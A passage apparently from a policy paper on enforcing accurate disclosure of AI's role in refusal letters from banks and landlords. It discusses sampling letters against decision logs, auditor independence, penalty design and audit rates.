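Inspectors can find violations without waiting for a complaint by comparing a sample of letters with the logs behind them. Suppose one letter in ten falsely claims that an officer read the applicant's bank statements. An inspector who checks 29 letters at random has just under a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of missing every false one. A sample this small is enough only for claims that a log can contradict. Comparing letters with logs can't show that an officer gave the score more weight than the letter states, though tests with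 planted errors can show whether officers overrule the software at all. This is another reason to require role statements made of checkable facts, such as who opened which document and when, instead of adjectives like "supporting" or "limited".

The auditor's independence matters as much as the method. In New York, the employer hires the auditor and publishes the report itself, so it can withhold an unfavorable one. It could not do so if auditors also sent their reports to the regulator.

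Penalties for false statements about the AI's role can deter understatement, but legislators have to choose carefully what they punish. The EU's fine for misclassification applies to a provider that acted to circumvent the rules, so the authority has to prove a motive. A fine for any false statement of fact would only require comparing the letter with the log. Punishing mistaken estimates of influence would be unfair, because even a careful bank's estimate can be several points off. It would also push cautious deployers towards telling everybody that AI may have played a role. Wright and colleagues note that risk-averse firms often over-comply in this way. A regulator should treat that blanket statement as a failure to explain.

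With a $5 minimum explanation and a $1 million fine, the regulator in the illustration has to catch more than one in ten banks that understate. It could do this by auditing a quarter of all banks each year, if the audits catch half of the understating banks they examine. Auditing at that rate is realistic for a few hundred lenders, but not for every landlord with a dozen apartments. A landlord who refuses 30 people a year saves only $300 by understating and is unlikely ever to be inspected. For applicants to such landlords, the best protection is probably a single factual sentence in the refusal letter, which they can take to the attorney general if they learn it was false.
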